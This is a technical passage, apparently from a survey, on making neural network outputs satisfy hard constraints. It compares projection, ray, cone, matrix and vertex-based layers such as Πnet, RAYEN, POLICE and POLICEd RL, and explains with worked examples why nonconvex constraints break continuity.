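| JAXopt layer | 13 ms | 0.14 s | 58 ms | 19 s |
| DC3 | 1.9 ms | 2 ms | 1.6 ms | 25 ms |
| Πnet | 5.6 ms | 13 ms | 6.3 ms | 0.28 s |

The network with the JAXopt layer took about 14 hours to train on the large problems. Πnet needs only 50 passes on these problems, partly because it first rescales the rows and columns of the constraint matrix. Without this rescaling, the automatic tuning procedure chose 350 passes.

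However, IPOPT is a slow baseline. When the objective is also convex, the conventional solver OSQP can reuse calculations between problems. It then solves a single small problem in 0.6 milliseconds, about nine times as fast as Πnet, although Πnet is still much faster on large problems and batches. The pattern is similar for curved constraints. On a single problem with a 500-dimensional cone, the solver SCS took 11 milliseconds and Πnet took 12, but on 1,024 such problems SCS took 11 seconds and Πnet took 0.9 seconds.

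Grontas and colleagues also planned trajectories for fleets of up to 15 vehicles, with limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. They left out collision avoidance, which Πnet cannot enforce because the constraint is nonconvex.

### Moving along a ray

RAYEN (Tordesillas, How and Hutter, 2023) and a similar method by Konstantinov and Utkin (2023) start from an anchor u₀, a point known to lie strictly inside the set, and follow the ray from u₀ towards the raw output u. If u is feasible, they keep it. Otherwise they return the point where the ray leaves the set, which may not be the feasible point nearest to u.

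If the feasible set is the unit disc, the anchor is (0.6, 0) and the raw output is (0.6, 1.6), then points on the ray from the anchor through the raw output have the form (0.6, 1.6t). The ray crosses the circle where 0.36 + 2.56t² = 1, so t = 0.5 and the constrained output is (0.6, 0.8). The ray method moves the output by 0.8, while projecting it to the nearest feasible point, about (0.35, 0.94), moves it by 0.71.

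Rays make it easy to combine constraints. The layer computes the crossing for each one separately and uses the smallest t. For an affine constraint a·y ≤ b that the raw output violates, the crossing is at

t = (b − a·u₀) / (a·(u − u₀))

Constante Flores and colleagues blend the network's output with a safe output, which is the same movement with α = 1 − t. If there is no formula for where the ray crosses the convex set's boundary, bisection along the ray finds the crossing. This works because a ray from inside a convex set leaves it only once, which is also true of star-shaped sets if the anchor is well chosen.

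The anchor is hard to choose when the constraint set changes with the input. If the centre of the disc moves to (2, 0), the old anchor (0.6, 0) is 1.4 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc, and the vertical ray through (0.6, 1.6) misses the disc. The layer then needs a new interior point for each input, and finding one for a complicated set is itself an optimisation problem. The point also can't be very close to the edge, because small changes in the raw output can then cause large changes in the result. Rescaling can sometimes avoid this search. In a ride-sharing test, *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* handles a fleet whose size changes over time by dividing the outputs by the fleet size, correcting them on one fixed set and scaling them back.

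A ray layer is therefore the natural choice for a set that is fixed or moves simply enough that a formula gives the anchor. It is fast and has no iterations that could be stopped too early, at least when a formula gives the point where the ray crosses the set's boundary. A projection layer is better if the set changes freely with the input, or if the application needs the smallest possible correction.

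### Gradients lost at the boundary

Both designs can slow training. On the unit disc, projection sends the raw outputs (2, 0) and (3, 0) to the same point, (1, 0). If the correct output is (0.5, 0), moving the projected output left would reduce the loss, but a small change in the raw output's first coordinate does not move it. The backbone therefore receives no gradient from this example, even though its answer is wrong. A small change in the second coordinate does move the projected output, but at (2, 0) it moves only half as far as the raw output.

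Projection loses more of the gradient at corners. In the triangle from the previous section, it sends (2, −0.5) and every raw output near it to the corner (1, 0), so the whole gradient vanishes. A ray layer loses only the gradient along the ray. Losing gradients is harmless if the layer already returns the best feasible output. Otherwise, the network depends on other training examples to update the shared weights.

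Soft-Radial Projection avoids the flat regions by never returning a point on the boundary. Let q(u) be the output of an ordinary ray layer. The new layer computes

p(u) = u₀ + r(‖u − u₀‖²) · (q(u) − u₀)

where r increases with distance and approaches 1 without reaching it. One choice in the paper is r(ρ) = ε + (1 − ε)ρ/(ρ + λ). On the unit disc with its centre as the anchor, ε = 0.5 and λ = 1, the raw output (2, 0) becomes (0.9, 0) and (3, 0) becomes (0.95, 0). Different raw outputs now always give different results, and the Jacobian of the layer is invertible wherever it exists. The layer also preserves universal approximation.

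The gradient can still become very small. In this example the derivative along the ray is 0.08 at (2, 0) but only about 0.001 at (10, 0). The layer also cannot return an optimum exactly on the boundary, and it changes raw outputs that were already feasible, for example from (0.5, 0) to (0.3, 0). It is therefore unsuitable for correcting a network after training.

The paper tests the layer on a portfolio of 11 assets, with at most 25 per cent in each, and measures the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Averaged over five runs, the ratio was 0.70 for Soft-Radial Projection, 0.60 for RAYEN and 0.44 for ordinary projection. In the ride-sharing test, Soft-Radial Projection and RAYEN both served 84 per cent of demand and ordinary projection served 72 per cent. Using rays therefore helped in both tasks, but the soft contraction improved on RAYEN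 only in the portfolio task. Ordinary projection can still train well, since Πnet uses it and came within 0.1 per cent of the optimum on the small benchmark.

### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

Training the backbone without the layer and attaching it at the end, to avoid losing gradients, can fail. Grontas and colleagues give two simple examples. In the first, the task is to minimise x·y subject to 0 ≤ y ≤ 1. Without the limits, the loss has no minimum for any nonzero x, so the outputs grow without bound during training.

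In the second case, the objective is lowest at y = x + 2, but the constraint y ≤ x rules this out, and the best feasible output is y = x − 2. Projecting the unconstrained solution gives y = x, which is feasible but not optimal.

They also measured the difference on the benchmark with 100 variables. After eight seconds of training, the network trained with the layer was on average 0.22 per cent worse than the optimum. A network trained with penalties, whose outputs were projected only at test time, was 2.2 per cent worse. With 50 seconds of training, the gap for the network with the layer fell to 0.07 per cent, but neither more training nor more tuning improved the network trained with penalties.

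*Convex-SKM-Net* (Zhu, Zhang and Hou, 2026) reports an even larger difference on a problem with 100 variables, 100 convex quadratic inequalities and 50 equalities. With the paper's own layer, solutions were 0.012 per cent from the optimum when the network was trained with the layer and 3.9 per cent when the layer was added after training. With Πnet, the figures were 0.040 and 3.9 per cent. Since two quite different layers gave the same result when added after training, the error probably came from the network's raw predictions rather than the layers' corrections.

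Whether the layer is added during or after training matters less if the raw predictions are already good. Zhu and colleagues started from a pretrained predictor for a convex approximation of optimal power flow on a 300-node grid. Adding the layer afterwards gave an average gap of 0.052 per cent, compared with 0.038 per cent for joint training.

### What faster layers return if they stop early

Several recent layers exploit the shape of particular convex constraints. They differ in what happens if the user limits the number of iterations.

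Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, avoid iterations altogether. They forecast chaotic systems such as turbulent fluids, where a network that feeds on its own predictions can drift off to infinity. Their layer limits an energy of the form V(w) = (w − c)ᵀQ(w − c), so the feasible set is an ellipsoid V(w) ≤ b. Writing Q = LLᵀ, they send an infeasible raw output w to

c + √b · (Lᵀ)⁻¹ (w − c)/‖w − c‖

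For the ellipse w₁² + 4w₂² ≤ 4, this sends (3, 4) to (1.2, 0.8), on the edge. The result is generally not the point in the ellipse nearest the raw output. A raw output just outside the edge at (1.2, 0.8) moves to about (1.66, 0.55), so the correction is discontinuous at the boundary.

To keep training smooth, ECO blends the raw and corrected outputs with a sigmoid, which loosens the limit slightly. The energy can reach (1 + δ)²b, where δ = 1/(2kb + 2√(2kb)) and k is the steepness of the sigmoid. With k = 100 and b = 1, the excess is at most 0.9 per cent. The stability proof allows for this excess by requiring the energy to shrink by slightly more than that at each step until it is below a threshold fixed in advance. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test problem, unconstrained networks blew up within 2,000 steps, while ECO's forecasts stayed bounded.

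*SOC-Net* (Oh, Min and colleagues, 2026) handles second-order cone constraints, ‖Ay + b‖ ≤ c·y + d, where all the coefficients may depend on the input. For example, if a robot's finger presses with force f_z and the friction coefficient is 0.5, the sideways force must not exceed 0.5f_z. If the left side of the inequality is larger than the right, SOC-Net usually sets both to their average. With a sideways force of 4 and f_z = 4, the sides are 4 and 2, so both become 3, which lowers the sideways force to 3 and raises f_z to 6. The nearest feasible point would have been a sideways force of 2.4 and f_z = 4.8.

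Sometimes no output can produce the averaged values. SOC-Net then uses Newton's method to solve an equation with one unknown. It converts any approximate solution into a point on the boundary, so stopping early makes the correction less accurate, but the output still satisfies the constraints.

This guarantee requires the constraints to be separable, meaning the layer can adjust the values in each constraint independently of the others. Friction limits at different fingers are separable, but a disc and another limit on the same two outputs are not. In a test with four contact points, a penalised network broke a friction limit on 0.19 per cent of inputs, while SOC-Net's largest violation was rounding error. SOC-Net processed all 4,096 inputs in 0.18 milliseconds, while a conventional solver took about two seconds.

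Stability certificates in control often require a matrix that depends on the network's outputs to have no negative eigenvalues. *LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) handles these constraints, called linear matrix inequalities, with the same kind of splitting as Πnet. Suppose the matrix has 1s on its diagonal and y in the other two positions. Its eigenvalues are 1 + y and 1 − y, which are 3 and −1 when y = 2. Replacing −1 with 0 gives a matrix with 1.5 in every position, which no longer has 1s on its diagonal. LMI-Net therefore alternates between removing negative eigenvalues and restoring the required form. It restores the form last, so if it stops before converging, the matrix may still have a negative eigenvalue.

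Oh and colleagues compared these approaches on a simulated aircraft whose commanded acceleration had to satisfy a cone constraint. They counted a flight as a violation if it broke the constraint by more than a relative tolerance of one billionth.

| Layer | Cost (lower is better) | Flights with a violation | Largest violation | Time per batch (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC-Net | 167.7 | 0% | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.03 |
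| RAYEN | 169.0 | 0% | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.87 |
| Πnet, 100 passes | 167.7 | 68% | 0.006 | 3.2 |
| HardNet-Cvx | 167.7 | 0% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 21.6 |
| LMI-Net, 500 passes | 167.7 | 23% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 209 |

The violation rates look worse than they are because the tolerance is extremely strict. Πnet's average violation was about 0.00001, and LMI-Net would have passed everywhere with a tolerance of 0.0001. But the results show that running a fixed number of passes does not strictly guarantee that the outputs satisfy the constraints.

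Convex-SKM-Net accepts any convex inequality h(y) ≤ 0 if it can compute h and a gradient of h. At each step, it replaces h in each curved constraint with its linear approximation at the current point. Because h is convex, the resulting linear constraint never excludes a feasible output. For the unit disc and the raw output (2, 0), the first linear constraint is y₁ ≤ 1.25. Moving the output to (1.25, 0) and repeating the step lowers the bound to 1.025 and then 1.0003. The output approaches the disc from outside and may never enter it.

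The layer handles several constraints at a time and keeps any affine equalities satisfied throughout. If it reaches its iteration limit, it returns the remaining violation and a flag showing whether the output is within the tolerance, so the surrounding system can switch to a fallback.

Zhu and colleagues tested it on trajectory planning for a quadrotor. All 3,000 test outputs satisfied the constraints to within a tolerance of 0.001, and each took between 0.9 and 3.1 milliseconds. Πnet took 76 to 304 milliseconds in their runs because they gave it 400 passes, the smallest number they tried that made all its outputs feasible. On the affine benchmark with 100 variables, where Πnet needed only 50 passes, the times were close, at 0.5 and 0.6 milliseconds.

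## Enforcing a constraint over a whole region of inputs

The layers in the last two sections correct the output on every call. A region guarantee avoids this by building the constraint into the weights. This suits a controller that must respond too quickly to run a solver, or one that must respect a limit only in a critical part of its operating range. The methods in this section work by controlling the affine pieces that make up most common networks.

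### Networks made of affine pieces

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a bias. The result, called the pre-activation h, goes through an activation function, most commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(h) = max(0, h). If h is positive, the neuron is on and outputs h. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0.

Take a network with one input and two such neurons:

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

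For x below 0, both neurons are off and y = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on, so y = −x. Above 1, both are on, so y = −x + (x − 1) = −1. The set of neurons that are on is called the activation pattern, and each pattern fixes one affine formula. The inputs that share a pattern form a polyhedron, as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) explains for networks of any depth. The same holds for other activation functions made of straight pieces, such as the absolute value, but not for smooth ones such as tanh.

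### How POLICE makes a network affine on a region

POLICE, the method of Balestriero and LeCun, forces all inputs in a chosen polytope to share one activation pattern, which requires checking only the vertices. A first-layer pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so if it is non-negative at every vertex, it is non-negative everywhere in the polytope. If every first-layer neuron keeps its sign across the polytope, the layer's output is affine there, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

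For each layer in turn, POLICE does the following:

1. Compute every neuron's pre-activation at every vertex.
2. Give each neuron the sign s that it has at most of the vertices, with s = +1 for on and s = −1 for off. A tie counts as on.
3. Shift the neuron's bias by s · max(0, −s·h), using the vertex where this shift is largest, so that all the vertices agree.
4. Pass the vertices through the corrected layer and continue with the next one.

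Suppose the region is the interval [0, 1] and a neuron has pre-activation h(x) = x − 0.2, which is −0.2 at x = 0 and 0.8 at x = 1. The signs are tied, so s = +1, and POLICE raises the bias by 0.2. The pre-activation becomes h(x) = x, which is never negative on the interval, so the neuron outputs x there.

Suppose a second neuron takes this output, v, and has pre-activation 0.5 − 2v. At the two ends of the interval this equals 0.5 and −1.5, so POLICE raises the neuron's bias by 1.5. The network's output on [0, 1] becomes 2 − 2x. Without the shifts, the output would have had three linear pieces, staying at 0.5 up to x = 0.2, falling to 0 at x = 0.45 and remaining there. The shifts also affect inputs outside the interval. At x = −1, for example, the output rises from 0.5 to 2.

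Matching signs are sufficient but not necessary for the network to be affine on the region, although Balestriero and LeCun state that they are both. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, even though both neurons switch at 0. POLICE may therefore remove kinks that already cancel out, which makes the network somewhat less flexible but does not weaken the guarantee.

POLICE recomputes the shifts for every training batch, so the network is affine on the region at every step, and gradients pass through the shifts. After training, the designer adds the final shifts to the stored biases once, so they add no computation at test time. In six configurations, with up to 3,072 inputs and eight layers, a training pass took between 1.4 and 6.6 times as long with POLICE as without it. Balestriero and LeCun expect a less naive implementation to narrow this gap.

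The timings for POLICE used a simplex, the general version of a triangle, which has only D + 1 vertices in D dimensions. The computation POLICE needs grows in proportion to the number of vertices, and many practical regions have more of them. For example, setting a separate range for each input gives a box, which has 2^D vertices. With 10 inputs, a box has 1,024 vertices and a simplex has 11. With 30 inputs, a box has more than a billion and a simplex has 31.

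Enclosing the box in a simplex avoids the large number of vertices but covers far too much extra space. The box with all inputs between 0 and 1 fits into the simplex where every input is at least 0 and their sum is at most D. In ten dimensions, this simplex has about 2,800 times the volume of the box, and the network would have to be affine on all of it.

### From an affine network to a satisfied constraint

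POLICE guarantees that f(x) = Ax + b on the region, but training determines A and b. Zhao and colleagues list it as a method for the equality constraint y = Ax + b, which is easy to misread as meaning that the user can set A and b. The shifts can also break a limit that the original network satisfied. In the two-neuron example, the original output is at most 0.5 and so satisfies y ≤ 1, but the shifted output, 2 − 2x, reaches 2 at x = 0.

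The designer must therefore impose the actual constraint separately, but only at the vertices. Any point x in a polytope is a weighted average of the vertices, x = α₁v₁ + … + αₚvₚ, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If f is affine on the polytope, then

f(x) = α₁f(v₁) + … + αₚf(vₚ)

So every output is an average of the outputs at the vertices. A convex set that contains those outputs also contains all their averages, so a convex constraint that holds at the vertices holds throughout the region. This applies to curved sets such as the disc as well as to affine constraints.

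A nonconvex constraint can hold at every vertex of a region and still fail inside it. For example, on the interval [−1, 1], the function f(x) = 2x equals −2 and 2 at the endpoints, and both values satisfy |y| ≥ 1. At x = 0 the output is 0, so the vehicle from the first section hits the obstacle. Requiring y ≥ 1 at both endpoints would restore the guarantee, but the vehicle would then have to pass on the right for every input in the region.

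When the constraint changes with the input, the argument applies to the pairs (x, y), so the set of allowed pairs must be convex. This set is convex for y ≤ 2x + 1 but not for y ≤ x², even though y ≤ x² allows a convex set of outputs for each x. For example, the constant function f(x) = 1 satisfies y ≤ x² at x = −1 and x = 1 but violates it everywhere in between.

### Keeping several pieces

A single affine piece may be too crude if the region is large. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) keeps a trained network's existing pieces and applies the vertex argument to each one. In one example, the network computes −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) for x between 0 and 2, and its output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The pieces meet at x = 1, so the points to check are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The outputs there are −0.5, −1 and −1, and the last two are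 too low. Lowering the first neuron's input weight from 1 to 0.8 changes the outputs to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, which are all within the bounds, so the constraint holds over the whole interval.

This is hard to do in general because changing a weight can also move the boundaries between the pieces. If the second neuron computed 2x − 1 instead of x − 1, it would switch on at 0.5 instead of 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore run two copies of the network. The first determines which neurons are on, and the second computes the values. They edit only the second copy, so the pieces stay where they are and the output depends linearly on changes to any one of that copy's layers. A linear program finds the smallest change to that layer that satisfies the constraint at every vertex, or shows that none exists.

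This enforces the output condition itself without a penalty, but the algorithm has to list every piece that overlaps the region. Sotoudeh and Thakur can list these pieces quickly for large networks when the region is a line segment, and for medium-sized networks when it is two-dimensional.

The second copy also makes the network larger. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) avoids the copy by requiring each neuron to keep a chosen sign at the vertices. This brings back POLICE's restriction, but a linear program now chooses the weights and imposes the output condition together, in polynomial time. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) instead bounds the output in terms of the new weights, again using a linear program. One of its tests trains a model of a geodynamic process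 to satisfy physical constraints. A later section covers checking a trained network over a region without changing it.

### Several regions at once

POLICE handles only one region. Suppose a network must be affine on [0, 1] and on [2, 3], with a different formula on each. Giving POLICE all four endpoints makes the network affine on all of [0, 3], including the gap. In general, the network becomes affine on the convex hull of the regions, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Applying POLICE to one region at a time doesn't work either, because the shifts for the second region can undo those for the first.

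*mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) solves this by giving each region its own activation pattern. For any two regions, at least one neuron must then be on throughout one and off throughout the other. mPOLICE changes weights as well as biases, because changing biases alone is not always enough. For example, if a neuron computes wx + b with w > 0, being on over [0, 1] requires b ≥ 0 and being off over [2, 3] requires b ≤ −3w, so no bias satisfies both. A negative weight makes this possible, since 1.5 − x is positive on the first interval and negative on the second.

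Choosing the signs and weights together for the best fit is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, so Ataei and colleagues use heuristics. For each region, a neuron takes either the sign it has at the majority of vertices or the sign of its average pre-activation over the vertices. If two regions get identical patterns, the method flips the signs of a few neurons, usually those with pre-activations closest to zero. A small quadratic program for each layer then finds the smallest change to the weights and biases that produces the chosen signs. A poor choice of signs can make this program infeasible. For example, no first-layer neuron can be on over [0, 1] and [4, 5] but off over [2, 3].

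The loss includes squared penalties, with a tolerance, for violating the output constraints at the vertices. The constraints are still soft, but a finite number of terms covers the whole region. For a convex constraint, the worst violation in the region is at a vertex, so the designer can measure it exactly after training.

One experiment trained a network to approximate sin x. The output had to equal sin(π/3), about 0.866, on the interval from π/3 to 3π/4, and stay at or below −0.5 on the interval from 4π/3 to 7π/4. After 1,000 ordinary training epochs the violation was 0.026. Up to 200 further epochs with enforcement reduced it to 0.0008, but the mean squared error outside the two intervals rose by 64 per cent, from 0.0044 to 0.0072. So "provable" in the paper's title describes only the affine shape, because the accuracy of the output values depends on the penalty.

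For an upper limit, a designer could remove the remaining violation by lowering the network's final bias by that amount, which lowers the output for every input. The equality on the first interval leaves no room to overshoot, but the designer could solve for the last layer's weights exactly if there are enough of them.

In the classification and regression examples, mPOLICE's enforcement added about 5 to 25 per cent to the training time. This is much less than POLICE adds, partly because mPOLICE does not enforce the patterns at every step. In the regression example, it enforced them every 50 epochs and once more at the end, and ordinary training in between can break them again. The time per enforcement step grew rapidly with the network's depth and width, and all the examples had only one or two inputs.

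Ataei and colleagues also present mPOLICE as a way to handle nonconvex input regions. They place two square regions within ten times machine precision of each other, so that together they approximate a nonconvex shape. But the constraint on the outputs must still be convex for the check at the vertices to work.

### Keeping a robot out of an unsafe region

A limit on a robot usually concerns its state, such as its position and speed, rather than the network's output. The network, or policy, reads the state s and outputs an action, which changes the state through the robot's dynamics. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, use POLICE to enforce an affine limit Cs ≤ d on the state. They train the policy by reinforcement learning and can run or simulate the robot, but they do not need its equations of motion, which methods based on control barrier functions usually require.

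Their idea is to place a buffer just before the limit, where Cs lies between d − r and d, and to make the policy push the robot back everywhere inside it. POLICE makes the policy affine on the buffer. The dynamics are usually not affine, so a number ε bounds how far the rate of change of Cs can differ from some affine function of state and action. The robot cannot cross the limit if, at every vertex of the buffer,

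rate of change of Cs ≤ −2ε

In the proof, the affine approximation of the rate is at most −2ε + ε = −ε at the vertices. Since the policy is also affine, the approximation is an affine function of the state, so this bound holds throughout the buffer. The true rate is at most ε higher, so it is never positive there.

In their simplest example, a point moves in a unit square towards a target at (0.9, 0.9), and a wall at height 0.7 blocks the direct path. The point can rise by at most 0.1 per time step, so it cannot jump across a buffer 0.1 deep. The dynamics are linear, so ε = 0. If the policy does not move the point upwards at any of the buffer's four corners, it cannot do so anywhere inside.

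The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics, a single affine limit, and an action that directly affects the rate of change of the limited quantity. It also requires ε to be a true upper bound. Bouvier and colleagues estimate ε by fitting an affine model to sampled transitions, which gave about 0.7 for a pendulum balanced on a cart. If the samples miss the worst case and the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Training is also not guaranteed to find a policy that meets the condition, but a designer can test the condition at the vertices before using the policy.

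The limits on the policy's outputs are also hard to enforce. A final tanh would keep the actions in range, but it is not piecewise affine, and clipping adds new kinks. Bouvier and colleagues therefore penalized out-of-range actions instead. A designer could still safely clip the finished policy if its actions at all the vertices are within the limits, because clipping then changes nothing inside the buffer.

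Their largest test used a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to reach a target below a forbidden box. The table shows results from 500 episodes after training. TD3 is the reinforcement learning algorithm they combined with POLICE, CPO uses soft constraints, and PPO-Barrier learns an approximate safety certificate.

| Method | Reached the target | Reached it without a violation | Episodes without a violation |
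|---|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 93.4% | 100% |
| POLICEd RL, no penalty for violations | 48.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| TD3 | 75.8% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| CPO | 2.0% | 2.0% | 89.9% |
| PPO-Barrier | 100% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

The second row shows that an affine policy is not safe by itself. This one was trained without a penalty, so nothing in training taught it to keep the arm away from the box. The comparison with TD3 probably overstates the new method's advantage, because TD3 avoided violations in 53.4 per cent of episodes when trained without the penalty, almost twice as many as with it.

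The theorem also does not directly imply the perfect score, because it covers a single affine limit and staying outside a box is a nonconvex requirement. The score is therefore evidence from testing, and 500 episodes without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

### When the robot cannot stop at once

The first version cannot enforce a limit on position if the action sets the acceleration, because a fast-moving robot cannot stop immediately. In control theory, such a limit has relative degree 2, meaning that the action first appears in the second derivative of position. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) extends the method to relative degrees of 2 and above.

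Let y be the limited quantity, v its speed towards the limit and y_max the limit. The new buffer includes the speed and allows less of it as y approaches the limit:

v ≤ β(y_max − y)

For the pendulum, y is the angle, the buffer runs from 0.1 to 0.2 radians, and β = 10 per second. The pendulum may move at up to 1 radian per second when it enters the buffer, 0.5 at 0.15 radians, and zero at the limit. To enforce this, the acceleration at each vertex must be at most −2ε − βv. With their estimate of ε = 0.53, a pendulum entering at full speed must decelerate by at least 11.06 radians per second squared. The distance to the limit then shrinks no faster than e^(−βt), so it never reaches zero.

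This buffer has 12 vertices, compared with 16 for a box in four variables, because the angle and speed form a triangle and the cart's position and speed form a rectangle (3 × 4 = 12). For higher relative degrees, the first factor (3 here) follows the Fibonacci sequence instead of doubling each time.

The guarantee is narrower than before because it covers only trajectories that enter the buffer below its speed limit, and only while the other variables stay within their ranges, such as a cart position between −0.9 and 0.9. A pendulum that arrives too fast may still fall. In the simulations, none of the new controller's trajectories that entered the buffer crossed 0.2 radians, but some trajectories of an ordinary network with the same training did.

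In a second test, a space shuttle descended from 500 feet and had to touch down at no more than 6 feet per second. The buffer covered the last 50 feet. With the new controller, the shuttle slowed enough to land in every trajectory that entered the buffer, whereas with the ordinary network it reached the ground too fast and crashed.

Both versions enforce one limit at a time, because POLICE provides only one affine region. Bouvier and colleagues say that enforcing several limits would require several such regions. Ataei and colleagues list reinforcement learning as a future use of mPOLICE.

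## What goes wrong when the allowed set is not convex

The methods so far all use convexity at some step. For example, the ray layer in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks* (Konstantinov and Utkin, 2023) requires the whole segment between an interior point and the boundary to be feasible, and POLICE's vertex check requires every average of feasible outputs to be feasible. These steps can fail when the set is not convex. Some failures affect only one kind of layer, while others affect every continuous network.

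### Ties between nearest points

A closed convex set has exactly one point nearest to any raw output, since the midpoint of two equally near points would also be feasible and would be nearer. The Bunt–Motzkin theorem gives the converse. If every point of the space has exactly one nearest point in a nonempty closed set, measured in ordinary distance, then the set is convex. According to Gutev (2026), in *Kirszbraun's Intersection Property and Nonexpansive Extensions*, Bunt proved the theorem in 1934, Motzkin proved the two-dimensional case in 1935, and Kritikos found the general result independently in 1938. So for every closed nonconvex set, some raw output has at least two nearest points. On a line, for example, a closed nonconvex set has a gap, and the middle of the gap is equally far from both ends.

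The tie itself does little harm, since a program can pick either point, but raw outputs just on either side of the tie are projected to points far apart. For the vehicle that must keep |y| ≥ 1, projection sends a raw output of −0.001 to −1 and 0.001 to 1, so a change of two millimetres in the raw output moves the vehicle's path by two metres.

The gradient does not reflect the jump. Suppose the correct answer is −1.2 and the raw output is 0.1. The layer returns 1, with a squared error of 4.84. A raw output of −0.1 would give −1 and an error of only 0.04, but the gradient at 0.1 is zero because the projected output is constant on each side of 0. A layer with better gradients, like those Soft-Radial Projection provides for convex sets, would not solve this, because 1 is already the feasible output on the right closest to −1.2, so any small feasible change makes the error larger.

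Projection onto a convex set cannot jump. Gutev gives the key inequality, known as the Kolmogorov condition. If a is the feasible point nearest to y, then

(y − a) · (x − a) ≤ 0 for every feasible x

This means that the angle at a between y and x is at least a right angle. Writing the condition for two raw outputs u and v, with projections P(u) and P(v), and adding the two inequalities gives

‖P(u) − P(v)‖² ≤ (u − v) · (P(u) − P(v))

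and therefore ‖P(u) − P(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖. Projection is non-expansive, meaning that it never moves two points farther apart. Lastruccio and Schweidtmann (2025), in *ENFORCE*, prove this for affine constraints and note that it does not generally hold for nonlinear ones.

The same right angle is behind Min and Azizan's approximation theorem for HardNet-Cvx. If g is a feasible target and f is the backbone's output, the angle at P(f) makes the side from f to g the longest in the triangle, so

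‖g − P(f)‖ ≤ ‖g − f‖

Projection therefore never increases the backbone's error, whereas their bound for HardNet-Aff allows the error to grow by a constant factor.

For a nonconvex set the error can grow. With a target of −1 and a raw output of 0.05, the error is 1.05 before projection and 2 afterwards. But it can never more than double. Since g is feasible, the nearest feasible point is no farther from f than g is, which gives

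‖g − P(f)‖ ≤ ‖g − f‖ + ‖f − P(f)‖ ≤ 2‖g − f‖

This holds for any closed set, so a network with exact projection can still, in principle, approximate every continuous feasible target function arbitrarily well. When the set is not convex, the network loses continuity and useful gradients, but its outputs still satisfy the constraints.

A result in *Chebyshev Sets, Klee Sets, and Chebyshev Centers with respect to Bregman Distances* (Bauschke, Macklem and Wang, 2010) implies that almost every raw output has a unique nearest point, so the ties that follow from the Bunt–Motzkin theorem are rare. But a continuous backbone may be unable to avoid them. If its raw output moves from −1 to 1 as the input changes, it has to pass through 0, which is equally far from both.

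The theorem also applies only to the nearest-point rule. For example, an L-shaped region can be made of two overlapping rectangles, one with 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1, the other with 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 2. The raw output (1.5, 1.5) is equally close to (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5), so projection is discontinuous there. A ray layer with its anchor at (0.5, 0.5) returns the inner corner (1, 1), and nearby raw outputs give nearby results. This works because the L is star-shaped, meaning the segment from the anchor to any point of the region stays inside it.

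### Separate pieces

Some problems come from the shape of the set and affect every continuous layer. Networks with ReLU or tanh activations are continuous functions, so their output cannot jump as the input changes. Suppose x measures how much more room the vehicle has on the right of the blockage than on the left. It should pass at y = −1.5 when x = −1 and at y = 1.5 when x = 1. A continuous network that gets both right must output y = 0 for some x in between, where the vehicle hits the blockage.

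When the inputs form a connected region (one that is all in one piece) and the allowed set consists of the same separate pieces for every input, a continuous network that is always feasible must keep all its outputs in one of those pieces. *Universal Approximation Under Constraints is Possible with Transformers* (Kratsios, Liu and colleagues, 2021) mentions an extreme case, in which the outputs must be whole numbers. Any continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to the whole numbers is constant.

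Training can shrink the set of inputs for which the network breaks the constraint, but cannot eliminate it. If the network computes 1000x and clips the result to between −1.5 and 1.5, it breaks the constraint only when x is within 0.001 of zero. That may be acceptable for a soft constraint, but a hard constraint must hold for every input.

The conclusion can fail if any of the premises does:

- **Gaps in the inputs.** If x is never between −0.2 and 0.2, a continuous network can switch sides inside the gap, where its output doesn't matter. An on/off input that indicates the side has the same effect.
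- **Pieces that meet.** Under the constraint |y| ≥ |x|, the two pieces touch at x = 0, and the continuous function f(x) = x is always feasible.
- **A discontinuous layer.** Projection can use both pieces because it jumps between them. Near the jump, however, a little sensor noise can change the side from one call to the next, so a controller that decides many times a second may have to keep to its earlier choice.

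### Holes

A nonconvex set can cause trouble even when it is in one piece. Suppose two outputs must stay out of a round obstacle, so that y₁² + y₂² ≥ 1. No layer for this constraint can do all three things we would ideally want: be continuous, always return a feasible output, and leave feasible raw outputs unchanged.

The raw outputs on the unit circle are feasible, so the layer returns them unchanged, and they form a loop that goes once around the obstacle. If the layer is continuous, then as the circle of raw outputs shrinks gradually to its centre, the loop of returned outputs also changes gradually and ends as a single point, which goes around the obstacle zero times. But the number of times a loop goes around the obstacle is a whole number, so it stays the same as long as the loop changes gradually and stays outside the obstacle. The layer therefore cannot be continuous. This is a form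 of the no-retraction theorem from topology, which states that no continuous map can send a disc onto its rim while keeping every point of the rim fixed.

Projection fails only at the centre, where it is discontinuous. It sends (0.01, 0) to (1, 0) and (−0.01, 0) to (−1, 0).

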